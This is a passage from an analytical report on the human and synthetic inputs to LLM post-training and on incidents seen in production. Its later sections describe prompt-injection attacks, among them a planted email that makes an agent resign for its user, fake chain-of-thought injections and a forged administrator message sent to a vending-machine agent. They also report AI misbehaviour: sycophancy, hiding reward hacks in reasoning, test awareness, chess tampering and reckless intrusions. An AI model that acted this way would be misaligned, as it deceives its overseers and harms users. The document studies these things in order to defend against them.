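| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | Mostly models | Mostly models, plus about 10,000 human-annotated examples | Mostly models, including a reward model trained on about 10,000 human-annotated examples |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | Public datasets and models | Mostly models, about 1 million | An AI judge for about 300,000 pairs, and program checks |
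| GLM-5 (February 2026) | Public datasets, programming contests, questions built with data vendors | Mostly models, plus expert human answers as examples of style | Fixed rules, trained reward models and AI judges |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) | Real users' chats, programming contests, GitHub issues, vendors' tasks, models | Other developers' models, several million | Program checks, AI judges and a reward model |
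| Nemotron 3.5 Super (October 2026) | Similar sources, plus 2,847 olympiad programming problems and generated finance questions | Mostly models | Program checks, AI judges and a reward model, with newly collected preference data |

*Compiled from the developers' reports.*

### Preferences that people still supply

Many recent models still learn from human preferences, often from the same datasets. For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on 82,000 preference pairs. About 50,000 of them came from HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3, both annotated by people. For *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), it used HelpSteer3 again, along with some generated safety data and votes from a public website where people compare chatbots.

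Reusing old labels does not always work. Lambert wrote in 2024 that his former team at Hugging Face had tried and failed, on a small contract, to improve one model with preference data collected for another. NVIDIA's labels may stay useful for longer because the company uses them to train reward models, which can then score a new model's answers.

Some of the other pairs of good and bad answers in *Nemotron-Cascade* were synthetic. NVIDIA generated the bad answers with a stronger model and the good ones with a weaker model, because a reward model could otherwise tell them apart too easily. Asking a strong model for subtly wrong answers did not work.

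Human preferences also come later in training than they used to. For both *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA trained the model on tasks with verifiable rewards before using RLHF. For Super, RLHF was meant to improve instruction following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA combined the two kinds of reinforcement learning, then trained several specialist models, including one for reasoning, one for software tasks and one for chat. The chat specialist learned mainly through RLHF. NVIDIA then merged the specialists' skills into one model by a method called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The student model writes an answer, and the specialist for that subject gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The training signal is

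signal for a token = ln(specialist's probability) − ln(student's probability)

If the student gives a token a 20% probability and the specialist gives it 40%, the signal is +0.69 and the student becomes more likely to write it. If the specialist gives it 5%, the signal is −1.39 and the student becomes less likely to write it. The chat specialist supplied this signal for 20% of the prompts in the first stage and 30% in the second. The final model can therefore learn human preferences from another model's probabilities, without training on human labels at this stage.

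Lambert says that in academic experiments, synthetic preference data works about as well as human data, yet the leading developers still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. This may be because human data gives them finer control over how a product behaves, but he notes that nobody has studied this. He advises starting with AI feedback and expecting to add human feedback as a project grows.

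### Writing the questions instead of the answers

People who once wrote example answers now more often write hard questions. For GLM-5, Zhipu worked with outside annotation companies to create mathematics and science questions, some of which a model can answer only by using tools. It kept questions that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could solve.

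For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA worked with data vendors on questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer. It also used office tasks from the data company AfterQuery that require a finished product, such as a spreadsheet or a report. Other AI models then produced the example solutions.

People wrote many of the remaining problems for other purposes, such as programming contests or reporting software bugs on GitHub. NVIDIA had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, write about 3.5 million solutions to contest problems. The human contribution to this part of the data is the problems and their tests, which already existed and cost NVIDIA little.

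Turning a bug report into a training task takes more work. The model has to fix the bug in a copy of the software, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. But the software's version history may contain the real fix, which the model could copy. NVIDIA therefore deleted all later changes from the history and blocked commands that could download them again.

Developers have also started to automate task writing. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used a model to write finance questions from company filings, and other model runs voted on whether each question had a sound answer. NVIDIA had compared its existing questions with the categories of a public finance benchmark and generated more where it found gaps, so the benchmark's designers helped decide what Nemotron practiced.

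Nemotron 3 Ultra's recipe also includes automated red teaming. An attacker model hid instructions in material such as support tickets and rewrote them until a weaker model followed them. NVIDIA kept the successful attacks and trained a specialist model to resist them. A program counts an attack as resisted unless the agent uses the tool the attack targeted, with the attacker's inputs. This check needs no human labels, but it would miss attacks that misled the agent in some other way.

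Experts still write answers where models have a recognizable weakness. Zhipu found that training only on generated answers made its model's writing verbose and formulaic, so it added answers by skilled human writers as examples of style. There may be few such answers, but a model could not have learned the same things from other models' output alone.

### Principles and rubrics

Written standards have partly replaced individual rankings. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes a constitution as a general distribution over criteria, and a rubric as the criteria drawn from it for one prompt. For example, an airline's constitution might require accuracy about customers' rights, and the rubric for a question about a lost bag would then include a criterion about the deadline for claims.

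People usually write the principles, but models can write the rubrics. Lambert reproduces a prompt that has a model write 7 to 20 criteria per science question. An answer earns 1 to 5 points for each good feature and loses only 1 or 2 for each common mistake. One with three 5-point features and one 2-point mistake would therefore score 13 out of 15, even if the mistake made it useless. Mahmoud and colleagues found this weakness in rubrics that mostly list what an answer should contain.

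*Rubricon* (2026) tests machine-written rubrics as a training reward. A 9-billion-parameter model was trained on 1,204 medical prompts, and its answers to 500 others were graded against expert-written rubrics. The model scored higher when trained with Rubricon's rubrics than with those from an earlier automatic method. The experiment did not compare training on machine-written rubrics with training on expert-written ones. The same AI judge applied the rubrics in training and in the test, so some of the gain could come from the model learning what that judge scores highly.

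It is also unclear whether experts' time is better spent on rubrics or on rankings. *JudgmentBench* (2026) points out that few researchers have been able to compare the two in expert fields, because no dataset had both from the same experts on the same tasks. Developers' move towards rubrics is therefore weak evidence that rubrics work better, since developers may prefer them because they are cheaper to reuse.

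### People as auditors

Someone also has to check that the automated steps work. NVIDIA used a single model to translate English documents into 12 Indian languages, score the translations and rewrite the bad ones. NVIDIA acknowledges that the model may favor its own translations. People reviewed only a sample, and the company used what they found to improve the instructions and checks.

Checking an AI judge's work can take a lot of skilled labor. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), annotators spent about 500 hours, at $49 an hour (about $24,500 in total), deciding whether research reports and coding agents' work met particular criteria. Some of the coding records had up to 180 turns. Hired annotators reached about 95% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria, but an internal set of annotations for the coding tasks reached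 only 86%.

NVIDIA's results show why human checks are still useful. On its internal chat benchmark, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, Nemotron 3.5 Super won 52.7% of comparisons and the older Nemotron 3 Ultra won 34.3%. Public votes on the Text Arena website do not show as clear an improvement.

| Measure | Nemotron 3.5 Super | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Internal benchmark, AI judge | 52.7% | 34.3% |
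| Human votes, adjusted for style | 1420 ± 12 | 1426 ± 7 |
| Human votes, no adjustment | 1413 ± 12 | 1445 ± 7 |
| Human votes, adjusted for factuality | 1441 ± 20 | 1386 ± 12 |

*Results from NVIDIA. Human votes give a rating on a chess-style scale, on which a lead of 32 points means winning about 55% of the time.*

The newer model is ahead only after an adjustment for factuality. Its ratings are preliminary, and both sets of votes are for compressed versions of the models. But NVIDIA tracked the chat specialist's training with an internal chat benchmark, and a gap like this could mean that the model had learned to suit that benchmark's judge, a problem that only the human votes, of these measures, could reveal.

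### The market for expert work

The recipes name some of the companies that sell human work but seldom give its price. Those companies' revenue gives a rough idea of the scale of spending. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 60 times the low end of Lambert's estimate of what Meta spent on preference data for Llama 3.1, though Mercor's figure covers many customers and kinds of work.

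Vendors also publish evidence that their data work, though they have an obvious interest in the result. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, trained NVIDIA's model separately on each of five datasets from their company, Surge AI. Experts wrote the tasks and, for most of the datasets, rubrics or reference answers. Training on simulated office work raised the share of tasks completed on AutomationBench, another company's benchmark, from 14.8% to 27.5%. Training on software tasks improved results clearly on two coding benchmarks, less clearly on a third, and not on a fourth, SWE-bench Verified.

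Mehta and Chen compared each trained model only with the original model. They did not test whether machine-written tasks would produce the same gains for less money, which a buyer would need to know to decide whether the experts were worth paying for.

The rubrics for office work listed things the agent must not change, and breaking such a rule cut the reward to zero or below. After this training, the agent broke at least one rule in 32.5% of AutomationBench tasks, down from 37.3%. A version trained on questions about documents also completed more of the tasks, but it broke rules more often (40.0%, up from 34.7%). Experts' time may be especially valuable for writing down what an agent must avoid, because successful examples don't show this.

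Expert rubrics contain mistakes too. When AI models audited the rubrics in Surge's own document benchmark, they judged 49 criteria broken, and 27 others needed clearer grading instructions. With the corrections, the measured gain from training rose from 13.8 to 18.6 points.

### What the recipes leave out

The word "synthetic" can hide human work that went into an earlier model. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat data, NVIDIA took prompts from real people's conversations, had GLM-5 generate several answers to each, and used a reward model to select the best. NVIDIA collected no new human answers for this data, but it benefited from the expert human answers Zhipu had paid for to improve GLM-5's style and from the human preferences used to train NVIDIA's reward models.

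Recipes also rarely show how a model would have performed with different human input, because developers mostly report tests of training methods rather than of who produced the data. For example, NVIDIA found that Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 46.7 on office tasks with a short warm-up before distillation and 35.3 without it. But when extra training on Indian languages improved Nemotron 3.5 Super's scores by 5 to 10 points, the company could not separate the effects of the generated and natural text. To learn what human input contributes, a developer would have to train the same model with and without it, as Ashok and May did on a small scale.

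The largest gap in the published information concerns the companies with the strongest models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found that they had become less informative about human feedback. OpenAI gave details about InstructGPT's contractors, including their ages and countries, but did not say how many comparisons it collected for GPT-4 and later models or who made them. Anthropic published about 160,000 comparisons from its early work. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, it says workers hired through several data platforms choose between answers, evaluate them and attack the models, but it gives no numbers. Google says human raters compare Gemini's answers but also gives no numbers.

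Developers at the frontier may need more human work than the published recipes suggest. Zhipu could use GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to check whether a hard problem was solvable, and NVIDIA could train on answers from several other developers' models. Lambert notes that a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. It can have a model learn from its own answers with hints, or use problems that a program can check. Otherwise, it has to pay people who know the answer.

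## Reports from production systems

A training recipe covers a model only up to its release. After that, outsiders rely mostly on companies' own reports, and the companies choose what to describe. These reports still contain evidence that experiments don't offer, because real users and attackers behave in ways that benchmark designers did not plan for.

### Patching a browser agent

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf, so anyone who can put text on a webpage or in an email can try to give it instructions. Soon after Atlas launched in October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that users had shared working prompt injections, including one that used buttons to secretly copy text to the clipboard.

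OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company tries to find such attacks before outsiders do. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. The attacker drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on material containing the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker can revise and retest the injection several times before submitting a final version. Outside attackers don't have access to this full reasoning because OpenAI doesn't show it to them.

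In one successful attack, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's CEO. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email while doing the task and resigned on the user's behalf.

OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks that had worked and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses records of the attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's context. Peng and colleagues built their filters from a few observed jailbreaks, so they could not start until someone noticed an attack. OpenAI's loop produces its own attacks, although the company can also add techniques that it sees outsiders using.

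OpenAI says its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is good evidence that automated attack adds something to human testing. But OpenAI gave no attack success rates from before or after the patch, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The company also cannot count the attacks its loop missed, and a criminal with a working attack has good reason to keep it secret.

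OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully "solved". Experts cited in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025) called the risk "a feature not a bug", presumably because an agent has to read untrusted text to be useful. Because of this risk, users still provide the final check on the agent's work by confirming some important actions, such as purchases. OpenAI advises people to read confirmation requests carefully, keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, and give it narrow tasks.

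### Training a stronger attacker

In July 2026, OpenAI described GPT-Red, a much larger project of the same kind. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.5 as an attacker, using about as much computing power as OpenAI uses to train a production model with reinforcement learning.

Each round of training starts with an ordinary task, such as searching the web or fixing code. The training system picks a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender model send a secret key to a website. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, studies the results and submits one attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something an outsider could not reach, and GPT-Red then gets no reward. Otherwise, the defender continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red gets a reward if the attack achieves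 its goal, and the defender gets one for resisting the attack and finishing the task. Both models then learn from the result.

The defender must finish its task, since an airline's agent could otherwise resist every attack hidden in customers' emails by never opening the emails. The harmless requests in Self-RedTeam serve the same purpose.

With the same number of queries, an attacker that could see each result and adjust its next attempt succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts.

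Early in training, the attackers wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions. Later they discovered what OpenAI calls the fake chain-of-thought attack, in which the planted text imitates the defender's private reasoning. In one example, a user asked an agent to find customer interviews. A search result contained a passage, written like the agent's own thoughts, concluding that the agent had to upload an internal folder to an outside address. GPT-5.1 uploaded the folder, while GPT-5.6 noted that the search result contained strange instructions and ignored them.

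The attackers also learned to exploit the programs that graded them. In one task, the defender's instructions prohibited symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, having learned in training that such requests made the grading program record a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often used ambiguous cases like this. A defender trained on many of them might learn to refuse harmless requests, although OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that the company tested specifically for over-refusal.

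### GPT-Red against human testers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which human testers had tried to hijack AI agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

Not all of this lead comes from GPT-Red's training. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack for each scenario, and much better when it could try its attacks on the defender first, though GPT-Red did better still. The comparison also covers only part of a tester's job, because the competition fixed the scenarios and goals in advance. Wallace and colleagues state that GPT-Red is not universally better than people, who may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would never produce.

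OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a working system, a vending machine in its office run by an AI agent from the company Andon Labs. GPT-Red practiced on a simulated copy, then attacked the real agent with a message forged to look like it came from a trusted administrator. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a product worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. A test on one vending machine can't establish a success rate, but it shows that attacks developed in a simulator can work outside it. OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were still being tested at the time of its announcement.

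### How far the protection extends

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It reports that one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed one-sixth as often on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections as the company's best model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. In a direct prompt injection, the attack comes in the user's own message.

The sixfold reduction doesn't show how often the model still fails, since a fall from 30% to 5% and one from 0.6% to 0.1% are both sixfold. It also doesn't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because OpenAI had trained earlier models against weaker versions of GPT-Red and much else changed between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. A smaller controlled experiment provides better evidence of cause. In it, defenders trained against an attacker that was also learning became more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

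The results for GPT-5.6 vary enormously with the test.

| Test | Attacks that succeeded | Relation to GPT-5.6's training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | 0.05% | Same attacker |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 4.1% (94.8% for GPT-5.1) | Attacks from a related attacker |
| GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% | Same attacker, new scenarios |
| Especially strong attacks, and kinds of task left out of training | From 11% to nearly 50% | Same attacker, harder or less familiar cases |
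| Human testers' attacks from the competition | 0% | Different attackers, but attacks written in 2025 |

*The 0.05% figure comes from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the others from Wallace and colleagues.*

The 0.05% figure, though the most impressive, is the least informative because the attacks came from GPT-Red, which had also supplied the training attacks. GPT-Red's training ended before GPT-5.6's robustness training, so it can adjust its attacks while working on GPT-5.6 but has not learned that model's weaknesses through reinforcement learning. Nasr and colleagues found that many defenses fail against attackers who adapt to them, so training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a more demanding test.

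Even a very low success rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. At 0.05% per attempt, about 1,400 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one success, and at 4% it takes 17. Real attempts are not independent, and these tests did not include the other safeguards around OpenAI's products, so the true numbers could be quite different.

For the strong and unfamiliar attacks in the fourth row, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also left out some datasets and all of agentic coding. Some of the failures may be grading errors, which Wallace and colleagues say prevent any model from reaching a perfect score on some of the tests. The perfect result against human attacks is less impressive because people's attacks had succeeded in only 13% of the competition's scenarios even against GPT-5.1.

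At least one outside test suggests a gap in the protection. In Zheng and colleagues' tests of the ReSI repair system, X-Teaming succeeded more than half the time against GPT-5.6-Luna. X-Teaming tries to get harmful answers, while OpenAI's results concern instructions planted in material an agent reads, so the findings are compatible. GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, attacks over several messages and attacks in images. Training against an automated attacker seems to protect a model mainly from the kinds of attack the attacker was trained on.

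### An update that users liked

The faulty signal in OpenAI's best-known training failure came from people. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to VentureBeat (2025), the updated model praised almost any idea from users, however impractical or harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

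OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

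A small change in the weights given to different rewards can be enough to change which answer scores higher. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a candid answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while users' ratings are 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. With these scores, the flattering answer wins once the ratings make up more than one-third of the total.

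OpenAI's automated tests gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compared the new model with the old one on different groups of users, and the small number who got the new model seemed to like it. But the test relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and usage, so it largely measured the same signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win users' approval by flattering them would be likely to pass.

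The only warning came from the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good test results and released the update.

By Sunday, April 27, two days after the rollout finished, early use and user feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The prompt change was faster, but only restoring the old model removed the effects of the training.

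In this case, human feedback in the form of thumbs-up ratings caused the problem, and human feedback from expert testers revealed it. The ratings recorded whether people enjoyed an answer, whereas the testers compared the model's behavior with a written description of how it should behave. An AI judge trained or corrected using those ratings would have inherited the same fault.

OpenAI has not shown how much each change contributed. To find out, it would have to train and compare versions of the model that each left out one change. It is also unclear from this case how reliable testers' unease is in general, because companies seldom write about updates that felt slightly off but turned out to be fine. A developer could measure this by recording testers' doubts before every launch and checking later which were justified.

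OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also said it would treat faults in a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The new tests should catch sycophancy if it returns, but OpenAI will again depend on people to notice faults it hasn't yet identified.

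### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers often read a model's written reasoning to find out whether it is cheating, but training can make this evidence unreliable. Google gave an example in October 2026. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes a small training run that penalized signs of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. No production model came from the run. The report accompanied *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which introduced the company's approach to the safety and security of its new model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the report's passage on this run on the forum LessWrong.

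A model can avoid such a penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them. During the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end and mention 80. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell by only 10%. The 61% fall is therefore mostly due to the model writing less about its shortcuts, not admitting to fewer of them. A developer who monitored the run by counting suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had probably grown.

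In a comparable run where the penalty no longer reached the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since reward hacking often increases during reinforcement learning anyway. Google also analyzed an existing run instead of designing an experiment, so the size of the effect could be very different in a larger model.

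In the automated repair experiments by Chen and colleagues, a monitor looked for cheating partly by reading the repair agents' reasoning, which works only if the agents write down what they plan to do. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) explains why they often do. On a hard task, a model has to use its written reasoning to work out the answer, so the reasoning must contain the relevant information. This doesn't guarantee that people can understand the reasoning, but they usually can because models learned to write from human language. Google DeepMind has also studied when developers can train on the reasoning and still keep it understandable.

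Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at this, which nobody knew when Google released it because the benchmark for it did not yet exist. Inspecting the finished work is a safer way to look for shortcuts than reading the reasoning. The developer can then track what share of the shortcuts found there also appears in the reasoning, and treat a decline as a warning.

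### Models that suspect a test

Every method of finding failures before release depends on the model behaving in tests as it will in use, which has become doubtful. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

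A model can suspect a test and still behave as it otherwise would, so this figure doesn't show that the results were wrong, but it does make them hard to check. A developer could compare the model's behavior in conversations where it wrote that it was suspicious with its behavior in the rest, but in a test of 500 conversations, the rest would number only 20. If the model behaved well in all 500, the developer could be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.6% of the time in conversations like those. Good behavior in 20 conversations would rule out only rates above about 14% at the same confidence level. The model may also have been suspicious in some of those 20 without writing it down, as Google's model took shortcuts without mentioning them.

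Developers now regularly include checks for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in safety testing. Google, for instance, has a section on both in its assessment of whether Gemini 4 Argon could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

A model's ability to detect audits is a worse problem when an automated procedure uses the audit to choose a repair. A higher score could mean that the model behaves better in general or only when it detects an audit, and a repair agent given only the score cannot distinguish the two. Real conversations avoid this problem because users don't write like auditors. OpenAI recognized GPT-4o's sycophancy after two days of real use, although all its planned measurements had looked good. But by then the model was already giving bad advice to the public.

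### Tests that reached real systems

Tests can also do harm. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a Palisade Research experiment in which models had to win at chess against a program they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs, and the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36%. Ward writes that by the summer of 2026 the same kind of behavior had reached at least three AI developers and real companies that had never agreed to take part.

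Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests of their hacking ability. The test instructions described the environment as a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

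In these incidents, the models seem to have behaved worse because they believed nothing was real, whereas researchers usually worry that a model which suspects a test will behave better than it would in real use. Test awareness can therefore distort results in either direction, and a developer can't correct for it by assuming that real behavior is always worse than the tests suggest. The evidence is limited because Anthropic investigated its own models, and four known incidents can't show how often this happens.

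An automated attacker needs similar precautions because its developer has trained it to cause harm. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases and uses simulated private data when training it to steal information. An airline could attack a copy of its assistant that contains only invented bookings and has no connection to the outside world. This would protect passengers, but a more artificial setup may be easier for the assistant to recognize as a test.
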